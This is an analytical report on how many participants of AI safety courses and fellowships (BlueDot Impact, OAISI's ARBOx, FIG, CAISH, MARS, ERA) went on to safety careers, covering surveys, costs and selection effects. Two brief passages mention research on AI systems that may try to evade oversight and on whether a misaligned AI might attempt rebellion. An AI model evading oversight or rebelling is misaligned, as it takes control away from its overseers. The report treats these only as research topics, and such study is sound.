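About 120 of the 168 participants, or 71 per cent, attended at least three-quarters of the discussions, which is good for a free online course with no qualification. By mid-November, 83 people, just under half of the intake, had filled in the feedback form. Even if all 83 had attended regularly, at least 37 regular attenders didn't reply, so the non-respondents can't all be people who lost interest early.

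The median age of respondents who gave their age was 24, with a range from 16 to 41, and 82 per cent of respondents were men. The course began as a way to help a Cambridge discussion group, but most participants lived outside Britain. Fewer than 84 were based in the country, and some of those had surely finished university. The organisers only added questions about background to the application form for the following round, so there is no reliable count of British students for this one.

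Respondents gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 when Erwan asked how likely they were to recommend the course to someone interested in AI safety. They spent an average of 4.8 hours a week on it, and overwhelmingly said it had been between two and ten times as valuable as whatever they would otherwise have done with that time. This comparison isn't much use for measuring the course's effect on careers, because someone who would otherwise have watched television could truthfully give a high number without intending to change jobs.

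About 49 per cent of participants hadn't changed how concerned they were about risks from AI, 42 per cent had become more concerned, 5 per cent had become less concerned, and the rest were unsure. Those who became more concerned said, among other things, that they had seen how few people worked on the problem and how few promising solutions there were. Those who became less concerned felt they understood the subject better and had noticed how much the researchers disagreed.

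### A ten-point rise

Erwan's main result on careers was that participants' likelihood of pursuing a career in AI safety rose by an average of 10 per cent, meaning percentage points. On average, respondents put their likelihood at 57.5 per cent before the course and 68 per cent after it. This was a rise of 10.5 points, or about 18 per cent of the starting figure.

Before the first discussion, the average respondent already thought they were more likely than not to pursue a career in AI safety. The course mainly helped people who were already considering the field decide whether to enter it, and a student who had barely heard of AI safety might have responded quite differently.

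Erwan asked for both numbers in the same survey, after the course had finished, because applicants who want a place may exaggerate their commitment. An answer on the application form would probably have been too high, making the course seem to achieve less than it did. But someone who has just enjoyed a seven-week course may underestimate how interested they were before it, especially when the person asking ran it. He would have done better to ask at both points and compare the answers.

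The missing replies matter more. Suppose that the 83 people who answered rose by 10.5 points on average, and that the other 85 didn't change at all. The average for the whole intake is then

(83 × 10.5 + 85 × 0) ÷ 168 ≈ 5.2 points,

or about half the reported rise. If the people who didn't reply had changed just as much as those who did, the average would still be 10.5. It would fall to zero only if they had become about ten points less likely to pursue a safety career, which seems unlikely for a group that included so many regular attenders. Something between five and ten points is a reasonable guess at how much participants thought they had changed.

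If everyone who replied was right about their own chances, adding up the probabilities suggests that about 56 of the 83 would pursue a career in AI safety, compared with 48 on their earlier estimates, a difference of nearly nine people. But they were scattered around the world, and wanting a career in AI safety does not guarantee getting one, as Erwan warned that there were few jobs.

The facilitators were more cautious about their participants' prospects. The 15 who sent feedback thought on average that 1.5 of the about five people in their cohort were at least 80 per cent likely to pursue a safety career. The two estimates don't strictly conflict, because someone with a 75 per cent chance would raise the participants' average without meeting the facilitators' threshold. The facilitators had also known the participants for only a few weeks, and they weren't estimating how much the course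 had changed them.

### Whether they would have got there anyway

Even an accurate before-and-after figure would include changes the course didn't cause. Participants spent the summer talking to friends and reading other things, and some would have become more interested in AI safety anyway. There was no comparison group. The roughly 90 to 100 applicants who didn't get a place would have been a natural one to follow up, though an imperfect one, since the organisers had chosen the people who seemed to fit best.

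Some people working on AI safety had doubted that a course was needed. They had taught themselves from the original papers and thought anyone serious could do the same. The co-founder who had run the old discussion group agreed that such people might well make good researchers, but said that even they waste time assembling a curriculum alone and can easily miss the most important work. If that's right, much of the benefit for the strongest participants was speed. One participant expected to have read most of the material eventually, and thought the course had brought the best of it forward by months or years. Another had already planned to leave a job around January 2022 to spend more time on AI safety, and found that the weekly meetings made it easier to follow through.

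Other comments suggest a larger effect. One person would probably not have taken AI safety seriously without the course. A master's student was considering including the subject in a thesis, and thought this would probably not have happened otherwise. The organisers hoped for these changes, but Erwan chose the comments from anonymous forms to illustrate a range of views, so they don't show how common such changes were.

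He also reported, without giving numbers, that participants had gone on to work at machine-learning laboratories, win scholarships from large funders and help build the field. A job at such a laboratory may have nothing to do with safety, and a participant who went on to make AI systems more capable would count against the course. Some critics had worried from the start that a course about AGI would inspire people to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. The organisers answered that most applicants said they wanted to work on safety, which is somewhat reassuring.

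### The people who decided against it

One participant had been considering AI safety on and off for five years and finished the course fairly sure that it was the wrong career for them, at least for now, because the work didn't match their interests closely enough. They still planned to follow the field for pleasure.

On the survey's main measure, this person counts against the course. If their likelihood fell from 50 per cent to 10, four other people's would have to rise by ten points each to offset it. Yet a few weeks of evening reading is a quick way to settle a question that has bothered someone for five years, and takes much less time than finding out halfway through a doctorate. The average doesn't show how many others made the same decision. People who had lost interest in the field may also have been less likely to fill in a long form about it.

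Erwan planned to tell the next participants that AI safety was unlikely to be the best career for all of them. He thought many could do more good working on other problems, especially ones where progress was easier. He also wondered whether there should be a separate course that weighed the arguments for and against prioritising AI safety, since this one mostly introduced the arguments in favour.

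He planned to record more systematically what participants did next. The organisers at the time counted the next round, in early 2022, as the third, but *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024), a follow-up of that round's participants, calls it the second.

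## Where the 2022 course's participants went

The next round began in January 2022 and was about twice the size of the summer one. Ngo again designed the curriculum, and Erwan ran the course with Jamie Bernardi while both worked at EA Cambridge. They received 450 applications and offered places to 342 people, at about £440 per person. Two years later the same team, which had by then set up BlueDot Impact, tried to find out what all 342 had gone on to do.

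### From 18 to 123

The application forms asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, any experience in AI safety, and career plans. From these, staff judged that 18 of the 342 participants were already working on AI safety when they were accepted. Staff then checked everyone's LinkedIn pages, personal websites and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and surveyed alumni in January 2024. They concluded that 123 people were working on AI safety more or less full-time, 105 more than at the start.

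Leaving out the original 18, that means nearly a third of the other 324 had entered the field in about two years. This is much better evidence than the 2021 survey, because staff searched for every participant, so the result depends less on who chose to respond, and because having a job is firmer evidence than intending to get one. The 2021 respondents had put their chances of a safety career at 68 per cent after their course. If the 2022 participants were equally hopeful, about half the number expected had entered the field by 2024, though some people would still have been at university.

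BlueDot gives the proportion as 37 per cent, but 123 out of 342 is 36 per cent. Staff may have miscalculated, or they may have divided by a number from 329 to 336, perhaps because about ten people turned down their offers.

A larger problem is that nobody knows how many of the 342 actually took the course. Erwan admits that in 2022 the organisers "had no idea" who was doing the readings or coming to the discussions. They had asked facilitators to report attendance on a form, but most ignored it. BlueDot calls all 123 people graduates, which would include anyone who accepted a place, never turned up and later found a safety job. Without attendance records, nobody can compare people who came every week with people who dropped out early, which would have been a simple check on whether the course mattered.

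The staff also had less evidence for 2022. They used only application forms, whereas for 2024 they also used websites, blogs and survey answers. More searching usually finds more people, so the 2022 count of 18 may be somewhat low. BlueDot doesn't list the jobs it counted, which could include doctorates, independent research on a grant, or running AI safety courses. A stricter assessor would probably have counted fewer than 123, but would have to reclassify many people to undo a sevenfold rise.

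BlueDot Impact was also assessing its own work and stood to benefit from a good result. In its *Case for support 2024 2026*, it asked donors for $5 million and described the 123 as working in "impactful AI safety roles". The original analysis, which the document dates to May 2024, found only that they worked on AI safety.

### The twenty who had other plans, or none

To estimate how many of the 105 owed their careers to the course, BlueDot Impact staff reread their applications. Eighty-five had wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans to do so. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, because they either intended to do something else or hadn't done any career planning. Staff compared these plans with what the 20 had done since, read their survey answers, and concluded that "most of the 20" wouldn't be working on AI safety without the course. By the end of the same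 post, BlueDot Impact credits the course with all 20, though "most" could mean as few as 11.

Some of the 20 would probably have entered the field without the course. An application form is a poor guide to what someone without a plan would have done, and a student who hadn't thought about careers but signed up for a course on AI alignment had not ruled out working in the field. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and over the next year anyone interested in AI heard much more about its dangers. BlueDot itself says that there were far more opportunities in AI safety by 2024.

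But relying on the forms could also understate the course's effect. Erwan had worried in 2021 that applicants might exaggerate their commitment to get a place, so some of the 85 may have been less sure of their plans than they claimed. Even sincere applicants often don't carry out their plans. If one in five of the 85 would have ended up in another career without the course, that would add 17 people to BlueDot's 20. It would help to know how many of the 342 wanted a safety career when they applied, and how many of those still didn't have one in 2024, but BlueDot didn't publish either number.

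The 108 applicants who didn't receive offers were a possible comparison group, and staff could have looked them up in the same way as the participants. If, as BlueDot estimates, only 20 people entered the field because of the course, the other 85 would have entered it anyway. Those 85 are 26 per cent of the 324 participants who weren't in the field at the start, so staff should have found roughly the same rate among applicants who were equally well suited to the field but didn't receive offers.

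The rejected applicants were presumably weaker on average, so a low rate of safety jobs among them wouldn't prove that the course worked. A high rate would be more informative. If a quarter of them had safety jobs by 2024, one could reasonably credit the course with at most about 20 people entering the field. If a third had, it would be hard to argue that the course made any difference to how many people entered. The most useful applicants to check would be those who narrowly missed a place.

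*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* uses the same method of reading online profiles to cover more than 600 people from nine more advanced fellowships, including ERA's in Cambridge. It gives a preliminary estimate that about 80 per cent still work in AI safety, more than double the rate for the 2022 course. But these fellowships pick people who are nearly ready for a job in the field, and the dataset includes current fellows, who are in the field by definition. The profiles can't show whether a programme's high rate comes from good teaching or good selection. A participant in the 2022 course who later became an ERA fellow could also appear in both counts.

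### What each career cost

The whole round cost about £150,000, or £440 for each of 342 people. The cost per additional person in the field depends on how many of the 105 entered it because of the course.

| People credited to the course | Number | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who entered the field | 105 | £1,430 |
| The 20, and one in five of the 85 | 37 | £4,070 |
| All of the 20 | 20 | £7,520 |
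| The smallest number that is "most of the 20" | 11 | £13,680 |

Even if the course moved only 11 people into AI safety work, it cost less per person than the smallest grant BlueDot Impact now gives to people who want to leave their jobs and move into the field. BlueDot lists that grant at $20,000.

BlueDot doesn't say, however, whether the £440 includes staff time. Two people spent two weeks reading applications, and one of them, or a colleague, then worked full-time for three months on logistics. The figure doesn't count the participants' time. If all 342 had spent 4.8 hours a week on the course for seven weeks, as the 2021 respondents said they did, that would be about 11,500 hours, or some six years of full-time work. Many of the 105 must also have needed further training before anyone would hire them, and other organisations would have paid for that.

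BlueDot argues that the course's effect on the other 85 also counts, because it helped them find suitable roles sooner and do better work in them. It bases this on their survey answers, but doesn't report how many people answered or how much time they thought they had saved. If the course brought each of the 85 into the field three months early, it would add about 21 years of work in total, and a full year each would add 85. If the 20 would never have entered the field otherwise and each stay for ten years, they add 200 years, so on these guesses the smaller group matters more.

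Speed matters more to anyone who thinks the important work has to happen soon. If only the next five years count, the 20 people add at most 100 years of work, while bringing the other 85 forward by a year adds 85. Someone with that view might find BlueDot's claim about speed more persuasive than its claim about changed careers, if BlueDot could show how many months sooner people had started.

### From Cambridge to San Francisco

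BlueDot Impact dates its founding to August 2022, in Cambridge. Its founding team had been mainly responsible for the AI safety course and a sister course on alternative proteins, and according to its announcement they set up the organisation to work only on courses. It had close links to the student group. A November 2022 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations*, introduces Erwan as EA Cambridge's previous executive director. Some readers of the announcement disliked the name because another BlueDot already worked on infectious disease and the new one was moving into biosecurity.

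At the start of 2023 BlueDot relied on word of mouth for applicants and still didn't track attendance. By the end of the year it had moved to London, added courses on AI governance and pandemics, and built software that recorded who came to each discussion. It could start a course every month instead of every four or five months. It also began to employ Teaching Fellows, who each lead several cohorts, whereas in 2022 the organisers had sent last-minute messages to people they knew, asking if they or anyone else could facilitate.

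These improvements made the course more expensive. BlueDot put its cost per student at £1,200 in 2023, compared with £440 for the 2022 round, and expected to bring it down to £550 in 2024. If participants in 2023 entered the field at the same rate as those in 2022, the cost for each person who entered would have been about £3,900, compared with £1,430 in 2022. BlueDot believes its later courses are far more effective, which would lower that figure, but it hasn't published a comparable follow-up of any of them.

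BlueDot's current account of its history doesn't quite match its earlier documents. BlueDot Impact's *About us* says it began as reading groups in 2021 and launched its "first AI safety course with 400 participants" in 2022. Erwan had earlier described the 2022 alignment course as the second, and gave the number of offers as 342. The summer 2021 round had applications, a curriculum and 168 participants, so it was more than a set of reading groups. The 400 may be a generous rounding, or may include facilitators or people on another course. If 400 people did start the alignment course, the 123 working in the field by 2024 would be 31 per cent of them.

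The number trained in 2023 also differs, at 900 in the newer account and 800 in the appeal to donors. BlueDot ran a pilot pandemics course with 100 participants that year, which might explain the difference. The earlier documents are safer for counting the people who have taken an AI safety course because they give more detail about what they count.

BlueDot says it trained 3,500 people in 2024, and by 2026 it had trained more than 10,000 across all its subjects. It moved its headquarters to San Francisco that year, although many of its staff still work in London. The courses are free and take 25 to 40 hours each, which people can spread over several weeks or finish in one.

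Most of BlueDot's early money came from Open Philanthropy, which first supported it in June 2022, two months before its official founding, and recommended £300,000 in July 2023. The next grant, listed in Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact General Support 2024* (2024), was £3,867,018 over two years. This was worth $4.98 million, almost exactly what BlueDot had requested in the donor appeal that cited the alumni study. It isn't on record whether the study persuaded Open Philanthropy. In June 2025, Good Ventures recorded a further $25,649,888 for BlueDot.

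Those three grants come to about $31 million. BlueDot Impact's *Startup studio* puts the total raised since 2022 at $34 million, so one funder had probably supplied about nine-tenths of it. BlueDot had five staff at that point. By 2026 it had raised $71 million and had 20 staff, with plans for 50 within a year. BlueDot doesn't say who gave the rest. The 2025 grant alone was more than eighty times as large as the four grants to Oxford and Cambridge safety projects for students combined.

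BlueDot has used the extra money to go beyond teaching. It argued in *Announcing incubator week v2* that training people wasn't enough because there were too few ambitious organisations for them to join. It had brought seven people to its London office for five days and given £50,000 to a resulting start-up, which works on pricing the risks of AI models for purposes like insurance. It has also run an in-person "Context Week" for people deciding how to contribute.

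Grants are now a large part of BlueDot Impact's work, totalling $12.6 million by 2026. It reports $5.3 million across 84 grants of one type, almost certainly those for changing career, or about $63,000 each. Applicants don't need to have taken a course. For someone with rent to pay, a grant may help more than any syllabus, but the grants make the course's results harder to measure. A graduate who works full-time on AI safety because BlueDot is paying them may count as a success of the course before any other employer has hired them.

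### One graduate in four

The newest claim on BlueDot Impact's website is that 25 per cent of graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role there, so it is unclear whether moving from one safety job to another would count. It also doesn't say which courses the figure covers, how many people it followed, or how it found out what they were doing.

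The difference between this 25 per cent and the 36 per cent from 2022 therefore doesn't show that the courses have got worse. The older figure covers everyone offered a place, whether or not they finished, and includes the 18 who were already in the field. Those people also had two years to find work. Six months is a short time to change career, so 25 per cent could be a better result if BlueDot used the same definition of the work.

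The definition of "impactful roles" is probably looser, though. A quarter of 10,000 people would be 2,500. In an interview that BlueDot Impact published in 2026, Erwan estimated that two to three thousand people work full-time on trying to make AI go well. Nearly all of them would have to be BlueDot graduates who found their jobs within six months of a course, which can't be right. Some of the 10,000 took biosecurity courses, and some didn't finish, but even 7,000 graduates would imply 1,750 such jobs. Either "impactful roles" include a lot of work outside the field, or the 25 per cent figure comes from a selected or recent group of participants.

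BlueDot Impact also claimed in a 2026 recruitment notice that hundreds of its graduates work at Anthropic, DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Anthropic and DeepMind employ many people who don't work on safety, and BlueDot has taught staff who were already at AI companies. The 2022 study at least separated people already in the field from those who entered it later, which the newer claims don't do.

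The later courses may do better than the 2022 one, partly because BlueDot shares information about its participants with employers such as Anthropic and GovAI to help them find promising candidates. A course could make a difference by helping a participant get a job this way, even if it taught them nothing new. BlueDot also now has the attendance records it lacked in 2022, and could use them, along with data on its rejected applicants, to run a much stronger study than the first.

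We can't tell from these figures how many of the people were British students. BlueDot Impact counted 2,000 participants from 120 countries in 2024, but it has published no breakdown by country or university, either for its later courses or for the 123 people in the alumni study, so we don't know how many still come from Cambridge. Many Oxford and Cambridge students who read the BlueDot syllabus may never appear in its records, because about 100 student groups, including ones at both universities, run their own versions of the courses. BlueDot planned to offer those groups its software in 2025, partly to learn who was taking part. Without that software, the only record of a student's participation is whatever the local organisers kept.

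## The AI safety groups at Oxford and Cambridge: programmes and records

The students who founded Oxford's technical AI safety group in January 2022 published a few of their records that September. They had held nine talks, with audiences between 24 and 73. Sixty-five people had signed up for AGI Safety Fundamentals, the Cambridge reading course, which the Oxford group ran in 11 cohorts. Most later organisers at either university seem to have published less about attendance, although their programmes have become longer and more elaborate.

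### The Oxford group in 2022

The founders expected students to start with a talk, then join a reading cohort of about six people, and then one of the group's research Labs. They thought much of the value of the talks came from the friendly socials afterwards, which a good share of the audience stayed for. Each Lab took only about an hour of an expert supervisor's time a week, which the founders thought especially useful if the field was short of mentors.

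Nine audiences of that size add up to between 265 and 608 attendances, but fewer people, because some must have come more than once. According to the group's surveys, an average of 69 per cent of the audience had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The share was lower in the reading cohorts, at 57 per cent, or about 37 of the 65 people who signed up, although the group's aim was to find technical researchers.

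Also, not everyone who signs up for a course finishes it. If the Oxford readers kept coming at the same rate as the summer 2021 online participants, about 46 of them would have attended most of the discussions. The founders didn't publish the actual number.

Their best evidence is that at least two participants in Redwood Research's machine-learning bootcamp that summer had never come across AI safety or EA before attending the Oxford group's events in the spring. The bootcamp was for people who wanted to work on alignment.

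Unlike many people who join these groups, the two didn't already care about AI safety, so it is easier to tell whether the group changed their minds. The group probably deserves some of the credit for how quickly they got places on a bootcamp, though a bootcamp place isn't a job, and they might have discovered the subject elsewhere a little later, especially after ChatGPT came out that November.

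### Recruiting through AI or through effective altruism

The founders claim that recruiting people through their interest in AI reached far more technical students than earlier EA outreach had, and the claim is easy to believe. EA Oxford's introductory course covers charities, animals and future generations as well as AI. A physicist with no interest in moral philosophy might never apply for it, but might well go to a talk about how neural networks work.

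The founders published no attendance figures for the earlier EA events, so nobody else can check how large the difference was. The two kinds of outreach also took place at different times, and a new group may attract people partly because it is new. The founders had good reason to notice who was turning up, but their comparison covers only audiences and doesn't show which approach led more people into safety careers.

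EA outreach may be better at leading people into safety careers than at raising attendance. Someone who finishes an EA course has spent weeks thinking about how to do good with a career, whereas someone drawn in by excitement about AI may enjoy the safety material and then take a job making AI systems more capable. But a safety group also needs people who can do the technical work, and those who are keen to do good may not know the necessary mathematics, such as linear algebra.

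The founders also worried that their audience was less diverse in its thinking because people came out of an interest in AI. They said they were working on this. Such self-selection makes the group's results harder to interpret, because a computer scientist who chooses to attend an event on AI safety is already more likely than most to end up working on it.

In their later note, the founders didn't say which parts of the account they no longer endorsed, and they made the longer document behind it private. Even at the time, they were reconsidering whether to aim to increase the number and quality of technical people pursuing safety research. Their experience gave other organisers a good reason to try recruiting through AI, but it is weak evidence of how much better that works.

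### OAISI's weekly meetings and its bootcamp

The Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI) runs activities for people with varied levels of experience. In summer 2025, it held a technical roundtable every Monday evening, where researchers discussed new work over dinner. During term, it had also run three-hour project evenings on Thursdays in the computer science department, and supplied pizza and project ideas. Beginners could attend introductory talks or take a course on the basics. Others joined a reading group on AI control, the study of how to get useful work safely from AI systems that may be trying to evade oversight.

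OAISI emphasised undergraduates in an earlier statement of its aims, but in a newer version it describes introducing "primarily Oxford students" to the field. It encourages members who know the basics to apply for research programmes elsewhere, including MARS in Cambridge.

OAISI's most intensive programme is the two-week, full-time Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford (ARBOx), which first ran in January 2025. According to OAISI's *Apply for ARBOx* (2024), a similar Cambridge bootcamp called CaMLAB inspired the syllabus. The fourth ARBOx was due to run from 28 June to 10 July 2026. OAISI holds the bootcamps outside term and charges no fee. It provides lunch, as well as accommodation for people from outside Oxford.

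The material comes from ARENA, a longer bootcamp of about five weeks. Participants build GPT-2 small, an early and fairly simple language model, from scratch. They then learn interpretability by working out how such a model produces particular answers. For example, given the words "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". Redwood researchers traced the parts of the network responsible, and participants may repeat that study.

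They also learn about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind people prefer. In *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, a former ARBOx teaching assistant recalls that the second bootcamp covered neural networks and interpretability in its first week. In the second week, participants spent two days on reinforcement learning and three on a project.

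Applicants don't have to be Oxford students, but they need some linear algebra, some Python programming and basic knowledge of AI safety. OAISI warned in *Apply for ARBOx4* (2026) that many more applicants meet these requirements than the bootcamp can take. It had hoped to add a second stream that summer for people suited to work other than research, such as assessing grant applications or explaining AI risk to the public. It thought people probably underrated such careers, but decided not to run the stream.

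### Whether ARBOx makes a difference

Lester, OAISI's president, worked on admissions and evaluation for the second and third bootcamps. He reports that participants gave an average score of 9.15 out of 10 when asked if ARBOx had helped them develop technical skills for AI safety. Of the 19 people who answered the survey for the second bootcamp, 14 were happy with its length and the other five wanted it to be longer. He also thinks much of the value comes from the confidence, motivation and sense of direction people gain, which they would struggle to get by studying the material alone.

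Lester himself warned that what people report at the end of a programme can be misleading, and said OAISI was following up with participants after six months. The follow-up would be a much better test. OAISI's advertisement for the fourth bootcamp listed places where alumni had gone, including Anthropic and Redwood, but gave no figures from the follow-up.

The best available count of where ARBOx alumni went comes from the former teaching assistant, who said at least four were taking part in highly competitive safety fellowships. One was in Anthropic's programme, one in MATS, a large research-training programme, and two at LASR Labs, which runs another. The assistant's hunch was that all four would have had a very good chance of getting in without ARBOx, because the bootcamp and the fellowships look for the same kind of person.

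If that's right, ARBOx is good at spotting promising researchers, and its alumni would do well even if it taught them little. JamesH, who helps to run ARENA, replied that the alumni's success could equally suggest that a structured course makes people better applicants. Four cases are too few to show which explanation is right. Participants probably learned something, judging by their scores, and the assistant recommended ARBOx over ARENA for people short of time. But we can't tell from either fact how many participants ARBOx brought into the field.

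Readers can also credit alumni's later jobs to the wrong programme. OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford*, which advertised the second bootcamp, mentions people who went on to Apollo Research, Anthropic, METR and OpenAI. They were alumni of ARENA, whose material ARBOx uses. A careful reader can see this from the wording, but someone reading quickly might count them among Oxford's successes.

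### Part-time research through the Future Impact Group

The Future Impact Group (FIG) began in Oxford in 2023 and offers research experience to people who can't leave their jobs or degrees. Mehta and Dawes argue in *Our Vision for FIG* that most opportunities to work on the world's most pressing problems are full-time and in a few cities, which shuts out many capable people. FIG's fellowship lasts 12 weeks, takes 5 to 10 hours a week and is mostly remote.

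FIG applicants choose particular projects. In the Oxford Group on AI Policy, one of FIG's research groups, teams of two to five people have worked on questions such as how a United Nations agency for AI might operate. Another group uses philosophy to study what we should want from advanced AI and whether it could be conscious. FIG participants have written blog posts for think tanks, helped write academic papers and prepared confidential memos for meetings with cloud-computing companies.

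Someone who completes the programme has done between 60 and 120 hours of research. That is enough to find out whether they like it and perhaps to get a reference, but this report doesn't count that as a move into AI safety work. Future Impact Group has named OpenAI, GovAI, a British government department and the office of the UN's technology envoy as places where past participants work. When advertising a later round, it referred more cautiously to *offers* from employers such as OpenAI and GovAI. It gave no totals either time.

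FIG began in Oxford, but its participants need not live there, and they include established researchers and people changing career as well as students. The number of participants is therefore a poor guide to how many Oxford students go into safety work. An Oxford student who joins may spend the fellowship working with a supervisor at an organisation in another country.

### CAISH's Fast Track and membership

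The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) has more staff than OAISI and a more clearly defined route into research. In 2025 it advertised for a programme manager to help create "a reliable pipeline from education to real jobs". Newcomers can start with the Fast Track, a six-week course that requires no background in AI.

Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *AI Safety & Strategy Fast Track* describes the version of the course that ran in early 2025. Participants first attended one to three introductory workshops and did assignments. Only those who completed the assignments satisfactorily could go on to the second stage, where they had to attend at least four technical or policy workshops of their choice. The course took about three to five hours a week, or 18 to 30 hours in total.

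This filter lets CAISH save its experts' time for people who do the work. But if half the participants drop out after the introduction and CAISH later looks only at those who finished, a high rate of safety jobs may be mainly due to the filter having removed the less committed half. A fair follow-up would include everyone who began.

The course takes place in person in Cambridge, and the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) expected nearly all applicants to live there or in London. Its application form, *AI Safety Fast Track*, invited applications from Cambridge undergraduates and graduate students, and from professionals and other students in the two areas. Most participants probably lived in Britain and some had presumably left university, but CAISH hasn't published a breakdown.

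People who know AI safety well can apply to become members of the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH). According to its *Membership Application*, completing CAISH's introductory fellowship is one way to show this knowledge. Members read papers with visiting researchers, such as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, and can attend a weekend workshop each winter. They also get priority for CAISH's research programmes and desks in its office.

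The office may matter as much as the meetings. It is part of a hub in central Cambridge where more than 100 researchers, technologists and company founders work on AI safety, biosecurity and related problems. A student who works there can ask people over lunch how they got their jobs, and someone may suggest applying for a fellowship, as happened to Catherine, the former Oxford organiser.

CAISH reports that past members work at the UK AI Security Institute, DeepMind, GovAI, Apollo Research and Redwood, among other places. Professionals can be members too, so some of these people may have worked on AI safety before joining. CAISH doesn't say how many past members there are.

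### MARS

MARS pairs people who want to do safety research with experienced mentors. It starts with an intensive week in person and continues remotely for about two months. In 2025, participants worked on their projects for roughly 8 to 15 hours a week or more. The name then stood for Mentorship for Alignment Research Students, but by 2026 "Students" had become "Researchers", which better describes a programme that also takes professionals.

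To select participants for the summer 2025 round, Cambridge AI Safety Hub gave some applicants a coding test or a written assignment. Mentors then set their own tasks and chose whom to take. For the round that began that December, the Hub warned in its *MARS 4.0 Participant Application* that applying could take up to two hours for each mentor.

CAISH covered participants' travel and accommodation for the opening week but didn't pay them. It offered mentors $30 an hour for about ten hours that week and for regular meetings afterwards. That isn't much for an experienced researcher, so most mentors presumably take part because they want help with a project or like teaching.

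CAISH planned more than 20 projects for the summer 2026 round. In one, participants would test how risk-averse leading AI systems are. The idea is that a system with the wrong goals might still be safe to work with if it preferred a good chance of a modest reward to a small chance of a successful rebellion. Another project would use advanced algebra to break a neural network into parts that people can understand.

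CAISH advertised this round well beyond Cambridge. Besides the University of Florida invitation mentioned earlier, it invited economics students at Columbia University in New York. It also invited computer scientists at Purdue University in Indiana, offering to cover their flights, meals, accommodation and visa costs for an opening week in Cambridge (Cambridge AI Safety Hub, 2026). But it told mathematicians at Oxford that the opening week would be in Oxford, and hoped this would encourage them to apply (Cambridge AI Safety Hub, 2026). There may have been two opening weeks, or the plans may have changed.

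If each project had two to four people, 20 projects would have had 40 to 80 participants. There is little evidence for even a rough guess at how many of them were British students. CAISH reports that earlier participants have published at major machine-learning conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML. Publishing a paper shows that someone can do research and may help them get a job, but many students publish one and then do something else.

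### The ERA fellowship

ERA's fellowship is much closer to a job. According to ERA's *About the Fellowship*, fellows receive £10,000, a desk in Cambridge, a mentor and help from a research manager. The best can stay for at least six more months with full-time funding. The fellowship now lasts ten weeks. In 2023 it lasted eight and was open to undergraduates.

Anyone aged 18 or over can apply. Applicants for the winter 2027 round spent about two hours on short essays, and ERA planned to interview roughly the top fifth, then interview the most promising again. ERA had 24 fellows in summer 2026, so if it chose them in the same way, it had at least 120 or so applicants and probably many more.

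The biographies in ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* show most clearly who comes to Cambridge for these programmes. Four of the 24 fellows were current or very recent students at Oxford or Cambridge: an Oxford mathematics undergraduate, a Cambridge engineering student from Singapore, a Cambridge doctoral student in philosophy and a fellow who had just finished a Cambridge master's degree. Another fellow was an undergraduate at Warwick and vice-president of its EA group. At least two others had older degrees from Oxford or Cambridge.

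Most of the rest had studied or worked abroad. They included a former adviser to the Spanish prime minister's office, an engineer who had helped build a large language model in India, and someone who had spent a decade at Google. ERA seems to have recruited an impressive group, but even by this report's broad definition, only about one in five was a British student.

At least nine of the 24 fellows mentioned working or training in AI safety before they arrived, including at least three of the four from Oxford and Cambridge. The Oxford undergraduate had already worked with Redwood, and the Cambridge engineer had run CAISH's student committee and taken part in both ARENA and MARS. ERA can't have introduced these fellows to the field, though it may have helped them a great deal.

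The winter round may suit students less well. It runs from 18 January to 26 March 2027, which covers almost all of the second term at Oxford and Cambridge. An undergraduate could hardly take a full-time fellowship then without interrupting their degree.

### What the figures leave out

Most of these programmes can point to alumni with good jobs. The table sets out the main figures on people and results.

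| Programme | Time required | People | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford group, 2022 | Talks, cohorts and Labs | 65 course sign-ups | At least two reached Redwood's bootcamp |
| ARBOx | Two weeks, full-time | At least 19 in the second round | At least four alumni in competitive fellowships |
| FIG | 12 weeks, 5–10 hours a week | No total | Some employers named |
| CAISH Fast Track, 2025 | Six weeks, 3–5 hours a week | No total | Some employers of CAISH alumni named |
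| MARS | About three months, part-time | More than 20 projects in 2026 | Conference papers |
| ERA | Ten weeks, full-time | More than 200 fellows in all, 24 in summer 2026 | 27 alumni named, with employers |

ERA has published the most about what its alumni do. Its *Alumni outcomes* lists 27 people who work on reducing risks from advanced AI, including four at GovAI and three at the UK AI Security Institute. ERA has supported more than 200 fellows, so these 27 are at most about 13 per cent of them. The proportion working in the field could be much higher, because ERA chose only some of its alumni for the list, and is unlikely to be much lower unless several of those listed have since left.

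At least one entry seems out of date. ERA lists an alumna at GovAI, but according to her profile on the same page, she now works on AI governance at Microsoft. She may still be reducing risks from AI, so the mistake doesn't matter much in her case, but it would if someone had left the field and was still listed under their old employer.

When ERA published profiles of past fellows in 2023, it said they were "not intended to provide proof" of its impact and that it was doing a separate evaluation. It later cited the same kind of evidence when explaining why it had narrowed its focus to AI. Four of the six alumni stories it highlighted were about AI safety, although ERA admitted that one could infer little from this about fellows who had worked on other problems. Success stories are a reasonable way to find out what a programme can do at its best, but ERA chose which ones to tell, so they are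 a bad way to compare causes.

One 2023 fellow thought it "highly likely" that without ERA they wouldn't be in their current job. Another from that year said the fellowship had fast-tracked their path into AI governance, which suggests they might have got there later anyway. Both accounts are useful, but ERA selected them from a much larger number of people.

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* does not rely on the alumni each programme chooses to publicise, but its estimate of how many fellows remain in AI safety combines ERA with eight other programmes. It also found that more than 10 per cent of fellows had gone on to another fellowship, so many fellows are probably counted in more than one programme's records.

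Even a complete list of jobs wouldn't show how many people entered the field because of a programme. If 19 of ERA's 24 summer fellows were working on AI safety in two years' time, the list would be the same whether 14 of them or all 19 would have been doing so anyway. The fellowship would have added five people in the first case and nobody in the second, though it might still have made them better at their work.

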